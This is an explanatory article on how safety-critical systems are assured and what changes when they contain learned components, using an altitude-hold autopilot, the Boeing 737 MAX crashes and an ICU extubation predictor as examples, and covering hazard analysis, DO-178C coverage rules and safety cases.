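# Assuring safety-critical systems that contain AI: what carries over from established practice and what is new

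## What does it mean to assure a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misbehaviour can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, heart pacemakers and nuclear reactor controls. In most industries that make such systems, someone must show with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and a regulator or independent assessor must agree, before it enters service. Engineers call this work assurance, which means giving justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, in this case that it is safe.

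Assurance practice developed first for machinery and later for software that programmers write line by line. Developers now also use, or propose to use, components in safety-critical systems whose behaviour comes from training on data. An old example and a new one illustrate most of the issues.

The old one is the autopilot function that holds altitude. The pilot selects a height, and the function compares it with the height that the aircraft's sensors report and raises or lowers the nose to close the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use this function to explain how engineers of critical systems work. Its requirement is short: keep the aeroplane's altitude within a stated range. In the simplest version a programmer could write the rule on one line:

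pitch command = k × (selected altitude − measured altitude)

where k is a number that an engineer chose for a reason she can give. Real autopilots contain a good deal more than this, but somebody wrote each part of it.

The new example comes from intensive care. A patient who cannot breathe unaided depends on a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Doctors must eventually remove the tube, a step called extubation, and they can harm the patient by doing so too early or too late. According to Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework*, a patient extubated too early may go into respiratory failure and need a new tube, while the risk of pneumonia, airway injury and muscle weakness grows if the tube stays in too long. They report that roughly 10 to 20 per cent of extubations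 fail within 48 hours. Nobody can write a simple rule for this decision, because doctors do not fully understand why extubation fails. Researchers have therefore trained programs on past patients' records to estimate the chance of success, and the clinician decides what to do with the estimate.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the danger, how often the dangerous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm when it does. Suppose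 an autopilot pushes an aircraft's nose down without a command. At cruising height, the pilots probably have time to disconnect it and recover. A few hundred feet above the ground they may have none, so the same software behavior carries a far higher risk.

The guide defines "hazard" only as a "potential source of harm", which is rather loose. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, defines it more exactly as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. At a nuclear power station, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies may depend on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so this definition directs their effort to the release. Bloomfield and Rushby instead place hazards in the environment. The difference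 seems to be mostly about where one draws the system's boundary. An aeroplane's dive is part of the environment if the system is the autopilot, but a state of the system if the system is the whole aeroplane.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a particular context, based on the current values of society. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean something stronger, protection from every hazard. They advise drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

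Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm that the surroundings may do to the system. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, similarly defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside". The two usually differ in intent as well. A sensor fault that sends an aeroplane into a dive is a safety problem, while a saboteur tampering with the sensor is a security problem. Engineers have to consider both because either can cause the same dive. People who work on AI often use "safety" for a much wider range of harms, but here it keeps its engineering sense, which covers unintended harm.

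### Safety belongs to a system in its surroundings

US aviation regulations define a "product" as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller, and an "article" as a part, material or appliance (eCFR, *Applicability and definitions*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA does not certify software on its own, but examines it as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane that will fly in specific conditions.

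The FAA does approve some equipment separately from the aircraft. Under the scheme in the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, a manufacturer can get permission to make an article by showing that it meets a minimum performance standard. Installing the article requires a further FAA approval for the specific aircraft. An aircraft maker still expects sound metal in a bracket and disciplined coding and testing in software, but these are not enough to make the aeroplane safe.

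Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact with one another and with the world, and nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one at a time. They illustrate this with accidents in which, on their account, no component failed. When Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, unfolded its legs for landing, sensors in the legs produced false signals. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements omitted it. The software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft was lost even though every part did what its specification required. Another accident involved thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after it lands but are dangerous in the air. Designers therefore had the software lock them until there was weight on the wheels and the wheels were spinning.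 On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the reversers stayed locked and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill.

The parts of a system include people. An extubation predictor with an excellent track record could still do harm on a ward where exhausted staff remove breathing tubes based on its prediction alone, or where the patients differ from those in the records used to develop it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that one cause of failure in complex systems is that engineers draw the system boundary around the equipment or the "algorithm" and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service.

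### Being safe and being entitled to say so

Assurance concerns what people have good reason to believe about a system's safety, which is itself a fact about the system and its surroundings. If a fire destroyed every analysis and test record that a manufacturer held for a new autopilot, the autopilot would be exactly as safe as before. But the manufacturer could no longer justify the claim that it is safe, and no regulator should accept that claim.

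Bloomfield and Rushby want any assurance effort to judge both how safe the system is and how confident one can be in that assessment. An assessor might conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a critical failure is below one in a billion per hour, and so expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Safety and confidence can change by different amounts. If separate teams develop the same function independently and the system compares their versions' results in operation, it very probably becomes safer. But engineers find it hard to show how often the versions will fail at the same time, so their confidence rises much less than the safety does.

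People can also be more confident in a system than its safety warrants. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries that had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. This is why the definition of assurance includes the word *justified* before "confidence". For ordinary software, engineers justify their confidence through a long sequence of analyses and checks, and they usually present the results in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

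### What a learned component is

A learned component of a system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. The best-known kind is the neural network. *An artificial neural network model for predicting successful extubation in intensive care*, by Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, describes a network with 37 clinical risk factors as input and a single output, a prediction of whether extubation will fail.

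A network of this sort consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇x₃₇ + b)

Here the x's are the facts about the patient, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the last layer gives the prediction. A first layer of only twenty units would hold 740 weights, and the largest networks have many billions.

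Developers choose the network's layout, but a training algorithm sets the weights using the records and outcomes of past patients. The algorithm compares the network's prediction for a patient with the real outcome and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over the whole set of records many times, until the errors stop shrinking. Nobody writes a rule about oxygen levels or muscle strength, and an engineer who inspects the finished network will find only numerical weights.

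A network can reach a low error by fitting the peculiarities of the patients it was trained on. Developers therefore hold back some records as test data and measure performance on those. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 70 per cent of their 5,202 patients, all from one hospital in Taiwan, to training and 30 per cent to testing. Of the seven methods they compared, the neural network was the least accurate, and the best was a large set of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. A decision tree is easier to picture than a neural network, but it is also a learned component, because an algorithm used the data to choose the questions and cut-off values.

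Chen and colleagues' prototype produces a statistical estimate. It estimated that one patient, a 66-year-old man, had a 35.1 per cent chance of successful extubation. When the researchers entered better readings for him, the figure rose to 72.5 per cent. The prototype labels anything below 50 per cent a low chance.

The test results do not support reading 35.1 per cent as meaning that about a third of such patients succeed. The published rates imply that the model predicted success for about 1,185 of the 1,561 test patients, of whom 27 failed. It predicted failure for about 376, of whom only 87 failed and the rest, more than three quarters, came off the ventilator successfully. One probable reason is that real failures were scarce, so the researchers added artificial ones to the training data, which would push the estimates towards failure. Had the doctors followed every prediction, 27 patients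 would have had the tube removed too early and about 289 would have kept it longer than they needed. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the model's usefulness. The model was right for 80 per cent of the test patients, while a program that always predicted success would have been right for about 93 per cent without identifying a single failure.

This model is a prototype, and the field is not much more advanced. *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients* (Bakos, Szabó and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies containing 76 models. When given one patient whose extubation would succeed and one whose extubation would fail, the best models ranked the pair correctly about nine times in ten. That is a good score, but it comes from tests on the developers' own data. Only five of the studies tested a model on patients from elsewhere, and Bakos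 and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet fit for routine use.

Engineers could also train a network to hold altitude, using recordings of flights. A table of weights would then replace the line containing k. Some established ways of showing that a system is safe may still work when the component is learned, but others may depend on somebody being able to say why the component does what it does.

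Several groups need to be convinced that a system is safe. Assurance helps developers make it safe and gives outside evaluators a basis for approving it, but Bloomfield and Rushby add that it should also tell those who deploy the system why they can trust it and within what limits. For an autopilot, those people are mostly trained and have specialists to advise them. For an extubation predictor, they include the hospital that buys it and the doctor who must decide at the bedside how to interpret an output of 35.1 per cent. The patient and family may also want to know why the tube is still in.

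## How is conventional safety-critical software assured?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional way of engineering a critical system as eight steps. Engineers on a real project go back and forth between the steps for years, but the altitude-hold function is small enough to take through all eight in order.

The work starts with the environment in which the system will operate. For altitude hold, this includes the weather, the pilots, how the aeroplane responds when its nose moves, and the altitude sensors, along with how and how often each sensor can fail. The system requirements come next. They state the effect the function must have on that environment, but not how it will achieve it. For example, the function must keep the aeroplane within 100 feet of the selected altitude.

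The engineers then carry out a hazard analysis to find circumstances in which the function could lead to harm, such as a nose-down command that no pilot asked for. To address these hazards, they write safety requirements that limit what the function may do and how often it may fail. They might cap the pitch angle it can command and add a separate monitor that disconnects the autopilot if the aeroplane leaves its selected height. In civil aviation, they must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

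Requirements validation aims to show that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. It often adds hazards to the list, because a remedy can introduce new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system for an electronics bay, which may itself fail. Similarly, the autopilot's monitor might disconnect the autopilot unnecessarily, and pilots who missed the change would think the aeroplane was still holding its altitude. So the engineers add a warning, consider what could go wrong with it, and repeat the process until they find no new hazards.

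The system specification describes how the function will work, including the one-line rule for the pitch command, the value of k, the choice of sensor, the number of calculations per second and the response to a missing reading. Programmers then write the code, and verifiers check that the specification and the code satisfy the safety requirements. They review the code, use tools to search it for errors without running it (static analysis), and test it by running it. Few projects use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Finally, the developers assemble an assurance case, the argument that this work justifies the claim that the system is safe.

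Bloomfield and Rushby regard hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case as the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process. They do not include checking the code, which takes up much of the budget.

### Methods for finding hazards

An aircraft maker usually begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and grade each failure by severity. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two other common methods, which work in opposite directions. In one, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take every possible failure of every part and work out how it would affect the system. An altitude sensor, for example, might read too high, read too low, stop sending data or freeze at one value. A frozen sensor is the worst of these for altitude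 hold, because the function detects no error to correct as the aeroplane drifts from its set altitude.

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a bad event and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here is a small tree for the autopilot, with invented figures:

- The autopilot flies the aeroplane downwards and nothing stops it. This needs both:
  - a wrong nose-down command, which needs either:
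    - an altitude reading that drifts too high (2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour), or
    - a hardware fault in the computer (1 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour); and
  - a monitor that is out of action at the time (probability 10⁻⁴).

Where either cause is enough, the analyst adds the rates, which is accurate enough for rare events. Where both are necessary, she multiplies:

(2 × 10⁻⁵ + 1 × 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

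That is three times in a billion hours. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor fails independently of the autopilot. Suppose that, to save weight, the designers let both use the same altitude sensor. When the reading drifts high, the autopilot descends to bring it back to the selected figure, and the monitor sees a perfectly steady height. The monitor now protects only against the computer fault:

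2 × 10⁻⁵ + (1 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

The event is now more than six thousand times as likely, even though every part is as reliable as before. Much of the skill in fault tree analysis is in spotting such shared causes.

Both methods look for things that break. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers accidents in which nothing breaks, such as the loss of Mars Polar Lander. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the information it gets back. With an autopilot, for example, the pilots direct the autopilot, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and sensors report the result. The analyst then considers four ways each command could go wrong: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon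 or continues it too long. The last step is to look for reasons each might happen. For example, a nose-down command is dangerous close to the ground. A fault tree built only from broken parts would miss the case where a working autopilot gives that command because a pilot has entered the wrong altitude.

### Integrity levels

The fault tree above has figures for sensor and computer failures but none for programming mistakes. Sensors wear out at rates that engineers can measure over thousands of units. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a warning from DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures.

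Engineers grade each function by the harm its failure could cause, and demand more work for higher grades. *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021) compares the standards for aircraft, cars, railways, nuclear plants, medical devices, spacecraft and industrial automation, and finds such grades across them, though their definitions vary.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four "safety integrity levels". According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), each level is a target probability of dangerous failure for a safety function, and the level also applies to the system that performs the function. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has levels A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign a level by judging how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where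 the failure would be dangerous, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. For example, steering that locks at motorway speed could cause severe injuries, cars are often driven at that speed, and the driver could do little to avoid a crash.

Aviation orders its levels the other way, with A the strictest. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) counts the objectives that developers must meet at each level under DO-178B, the 1992 version of the guideline. It describes DO-178C, the 2012 version, as essentially a series of supplements to DO-178B. The table also shows how much of the code the tests must exercise.

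| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | 66 | Every condition, with its own effect on the decision |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 65 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major: reduced capability or more work for the crew | 57 | Every statement |
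| D | Minor | 28 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | None | Nothing |

The levels differ by more than the number of objectives, because at higher levels people outside the development team must carry out more of them. Everything in the table depends on the severity grade from the hazard assessment. If the engineers grade a failure too low, developers and assessors can follow the rules and still do too little.

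### Tracing, independence and coverage

DO-178C requires developers to trace in both directions between requirements, code and tests. Suppose a requirement for altitude hold is that the autopilot must disconnect and sound a warning if the altitude reading is missing for more than one second. An engineer must be able to point to the code that does this and the test that checks it. An engineer must also be able to start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves. If there is none, the line may do something nobody intended, or the programmer may have made a design decision that nobody wrote down. Developers record such a decision as a "derived requirement", and safety engineers must consider its effect on the whole system.

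Independent checking helps because a programmer who has misread "more than one second" as "more than one minute" will probably write a test with the same mistake, and the code will pass. Someone else might read the requirement correctly. Oversight of the process is less independent. Rushby explains that the FAA relies for much of it on "designated engineering representatives", whom it approves but who work for the companies whose products they judge. They know the systems better than an outsider could, and there are more of them than the FAA could supply.

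Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) stresses that it is not a kind of testing. Testers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure which parts of the code they reached. If they wrote tests from the code, they would miss any requirement that nobody had implemented. Code that the tests did not reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

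Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must use every entry and exit point in the program, produce both outcomes of every decision, make every condition in a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. For example, an autopilot might steer only when the decision "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means the pilot has selected altitude hold, B means the left altitude reading is valid, and C means the right one is valid.

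Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false. B can make a difference only when A is true and C is false, so showing its effect takes two tests with those settings, one with B true and one with B false. C can make a difference only when A is true and B is false. That also takes two tests, but one of them, with A true and both readings invalid, is already on the list. All three tests so far have A true. A fourth must have A false while at least one reading is valid, since otherwise A would make no difference. Four tests are therefore the minimum:

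| Test | A: hold selected | B: left valid | C: right valid | Autopilot steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | true | false | true | yes |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | false | true | false | no |

Tests 1 and 4 show the effect of A, tests 1 and 3 the effect of B, and tests 2 and 3 the effect of C. If the programmer had written "A and B and C" by mistake, test 1 would fail.

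Even full coverage does not prove that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". All four tests would still give the expected answers and achieve full MC/DC of the faulty code. But the autopilot would steer whenever the right-hand reading was valid, even if the pilot had not selected altitude hold. A fifth test, with the function off and the right-hand reading valid, would expose the mistake. A tester thinking about the requirement would probably include that test, but one aiming only for 100 per cent coverage might not.

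The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions in a decision. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of the software in five airborne units, in which most logical expressions had a single condition but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while 37 tests would take less than half a second.

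### Why evidence about process gives confidence

Most of what an assessor receives at the end is plans, review records, trace tables and coverage reports. These are largely evidence of how people worked, and none directly shows that the software will not put the aeroplane into a dive.

They are persuasive because people can read the source code. A reviewer who looks at the line for the pitch command can tell what it will do at every altitude, including untested ones, and can see that a reversed sign would drive the aeroplane away from its selected height. Because she knows that the same formula applies between the tested points, a handful of tests can support a general claim. The record of a competent review is evidence that somebody had this understanding and used it.

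Bloomfield and Rushby say that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance. They add that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Test coverage also loses most of its meaning for neural networks, because tests can exercise every unit of a network and still reveal little about its answer to the next input.

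### The record, and the Boeing 737 MAX

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and all the failures have been in requirements validation and the steps that feed into it. Earlier surveys are consistent with this. Rushby knew of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software, and traced essentially all of them to bad requirements and none to programming errors. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no case in which anyone had attributed the destruction of a passenger aircraft to software failure, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. One of his examples is the thrust-reverser accident at Warsaw, where the software did exactly what its requirements specified.

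This is an impressive record, but the way engineers assign blame makes verification look slightly better than it is. Verifiers check the product against its requirements, so when it fails in a situation nobody foresaw, the fault lies with the requirements by definition. Faulty requirements can still kill passengers, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's remedies included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

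MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger it. Pilots could use switches on the control wheel to stop MCAS pushing the nose down, but it pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by the aviation website AirInsight, the company also raised the limit on each stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees. Boeing graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and so did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

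The grade depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that a crew would quickly recognise the movement, trim the nose back up, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the engineers only moved the stabiliser and did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that such a sensor sets off.

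On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that nobody had calibrated properly, according to *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019). It read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two sides' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the final few, and the aeroplane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aeroplane's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

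The FAA responded with an emergency directive that told pilots to do the same. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. Flight data suggest that this crew cut the power. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the power appears to have been back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and all 157 people on board died.

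Bloomfield and Rushby call the accidents a typical but egregious failure of requirements, because Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which reports the findings of an international panel of regulators, helps explain how this happened. The documents sent to the FAA included no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessments as the design changed. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decided on training did not fully know about it. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who gave approvals on the FAA's behalf.

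After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that if a compliant aeroplane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was at fault. The committee also said that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. If so, verification was partly to blame, and the clean record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe needs qualifying.

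### How well the method works, and what it costs

Nobody has shown how much each part of this process contributes to safety. Daniels found no public evidence of the defect rate of Level A software, or of any difference in defect rate between the levels. He cites one published comparison, by Andy German, in which static analysis found no significant difference between Level A and Level B software. That may mean little, since the two levels have nearly the same objectives. Daniels proposed an experiment in which teams would verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects they found.

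There is also a gap in the logic. Regulators want dangerous failures to be rarer where the consequences are worse, but the extra work at higher levels is about correctness. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. His answer uses the idea that software might be perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so:

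P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

More rigorous work lowers the first factor by making perfection more likely, and testing the whole system lowers the second. Rushby then makes a rough calculation from inputs that are guesses, as he more or less admits. Judging from the incidents, he thinks recent aircraft software may fail dangerously about once in ten million hours, or more often. If testing holds the second factor to one in a thousand, the Level A process leaves about a one in ten thousand chance that the software is imperfect. That is respectable, but far weaker than the one in a billion that aviation would need if it relied on the process alone.

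Factors outside the guideline may explain part of the safety record. Rushby points to experienced companies, slow change in aircraft design and thorough accident investigation, and worries that outsourcing is eroding some of these advantages. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), which draws on assessors' experience, argues that there is little hope of establishing at delivery whether a product is fit for safe use, and that only use in service, an "unplanned experiment", can show this.

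The work is also slow and expensive. In an industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers called the coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Tools have since automated some of the work. Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, describes how GCC, a widely used free compiler, gained the ability to measure MC/DC in 2024. But people still have to write the requirements, review the code and work out what the tests should be. People who want to cut costs argue that some of the objectives are unnecessary. Daniels replies that nobody knows why the process works, so a company that dropped some objectives might lose whatever prevents accidents.

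## What is a safety case, and what kind of knowledge can it give?

In a safety case, the developer or operator must state their claims about a system's safety, present their evidence and explain how the evidence supports the claims. By contrast, DO-178C lists the objectives that developers of aircraft software must meet, but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes an aeroplane safe. A safety case includes that reasoning, so an assessor can challenge it as well as look for missing documents.

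### From rules to arguments

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links its growth to three British disasters: the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 Flixborough factory explosion and the 1988 loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform.

The most influential accident was on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform destroyed by explosions and fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case to the regulator for every offshore installation. Before then, operators mainly had to show that they complied with detailed regulations.

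In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) describe two faults in the older approach. It encouraged "box ticking", in which people focused more on compliance than on the risks, and it held back new designs because regulators could not write rules as fast as the technology changed. Safety cases have since spread to railways, defence, cars and medical devices, usually alongside technical standards. Kaas and Habli do not attribute the later improvements in safety practice to safety cases alone, since companies also began to manage safety more actively.

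### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the autopilot disconnects within one second of losing its altitude reading". Evidence includes test results, analyses and maintenance records. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing one broad claim into narrower ones until some evidence bears directly on each.

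The theory behind this comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied in the 1950s how people argue in practice, for example in court. He distinguished six parts of an argument. The fault tree for the autopilot included a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for an altitude reading that drifts too high. An engineer might support it like this:

- **Data:** sensors of this design have flown for 4 million hours, and 80 have drifted.
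- **Claim:** the sensor in the new aeroplane will drift about twice in 100,000 hours.
- **Warrant**, the reason the data support the claim: sensors of one design fail at similar rates in similar aircraft.
- **Backing**, the support for the warrant: records of earlier sensors that moved from one aircraft type to another.
- **Qualifier:** "very probably".
- **Rebuttal**, the exception: unless the new aeroplane vibrates more.

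Hawkins describes most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable but does not guarantee it.

Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to set out such arguments as diagrams. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies for dividing them, circles hold the evidence, and other shapes hold definitions and assumptions. The reader starts at the top with the main claim and follows the lines down to the evidence. Rushby (2020) points out in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that a GSN strategy describes how a claim is divided, for instance hazard by hazard, but need not explain why the parts are enough to establish the whole.

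### A small safety case for the extubation predictor

Suppose a hospital wants to use an extubation predictor in one intensive care unit. A much simplified case, with invented evidence, might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the predictor is acceptably safe as an aid to doctors who are deciding when to remove breathing tubes in this unit.
  - **Definition:** "acceptably safe" means that early or late removal harms patients no more often than it does now.
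  - **Strategy:** deal with each hazard in turn.
  - **Claim 1:** high estimates rarely lead doctors to remove a tube too early.
    - **Evidence:** among past patients at this hospital, few with a high estimate needed a new tube.
  - **Claim 2:** low estimates rarely lead doctors to leave a tube in too long.
    - **Evidence:** in a trial period, doctors reassessed every patient daily, whatever the estimate.
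  - **Claim 3:** doctors do not see estimates that use missing data or another patient's data.
    - **Evidence:** in software tests, the program withheld its estimate in both situations.

A reviewer objects to the evidence for claim 1. The hospital has extubation outcomes only for patients whose tubes doctors removed after judging them ready. The tests therefore provide no evidence about sicker patients, but a doctor who trusts the program might well consult it about one of them.

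This objection is an "undercutting" defeater. It breaks the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. A "rebutting" defeater would be direct evidence against the claim, such as a series of patients with high estimates who needed new tubes.

The developers respond by changing the program so that it gives an estimate only after a doctor has recorded that the patient passed the breathing test the unit requires before any extubation. They also narrow the main claim to cover only those patients. The reviewer may then ask whether hurried staff will record a pass just to see the estimate, and the developers will need to answer that too.

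Hawkins works through a similar example, an insulin pump. Its developers have listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals another, allergic reactions to the pump's materials, so they add it to the list and a claim to the argument. When faced with the objection that patients may not use the pump as instructed, they respond with plans for training and audits, whose results will exist only once the pump is in use. Hawkins advises developers to keep a record of objections they have answered, so that later readers can see why the argument takes the form it does.

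### Fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli also use an extubation system as their example. They ask whether someone who accepts a good safety case knows that the system is safe or merely believes it.

They begin by treating "this system is acceptably safe" as a factual claim, because people already made the value judgement when they decided how much risk to accept. On the traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified.

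Philosophers have long recognised a problem with this account. Rushby illustrates it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. Something similar could happen in assurance if testers used a faulty checking program that passed everything and the system happened to be safe.

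To exclude such luck, Kaas and Habli adopt process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it reliably produces true beliefs. Their example of such a process is reading and understanding the results of safety tests. So if the system is safe, a person who believes this because of a good safety case can know it.

In a formal proof, true premises and valid steps guarantee the conclusion. A safety case is an informal argument, made in ordinary language about a changeable world, and its conclusion holds only if no exception arises. For example, the extubation system may be safe in one hospital with trained staff but not in another. Kaas and Habli therefore call the knowledge a safety case gives fallible, meaning that a person can have it even though the claim could have turned out false. They think informal argument suits safety well because more people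 can understand and challenge it.

However, even fallible knowledge has to be true. If the predictor turns out to be unsafe, the assessors who approved it never knew that it was safe, however good the case was. When they approved it, they could check only the justification for believing it was safe, not whether that belief was true. Calling the belief "knowledge" therefore adds nothing that a regulator can use. Rushby likewise argues that assurance should aim for well-justified belief, because only an omniscient being could confirm the truth.

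### Do safety cases reliably lead to true beliefs?

If justification depends on a reliable process, someone needs to find out how often people who accept safety cases are right. Accidents are too rare to reveal most of their mistakes. Suppose a developer claims that a system will cause at most one fatal accident in a million hours, and the true rate is ten times higher. There is still about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 hours of use will pass without an accident, and the false claim will look true. Accident records also can't show when assessors have wrongly rejected a safe system, because nobody operates it.

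It is also unclear what counts as the process. "Writing a safety case" covers both excellent and dreadful work. "Writing a safety case with this method, in this company, for this kind of device" is more informative but may have only a handful of examples. Rushby objects that reliabilism only moves the problem to the definition of a reliable process.

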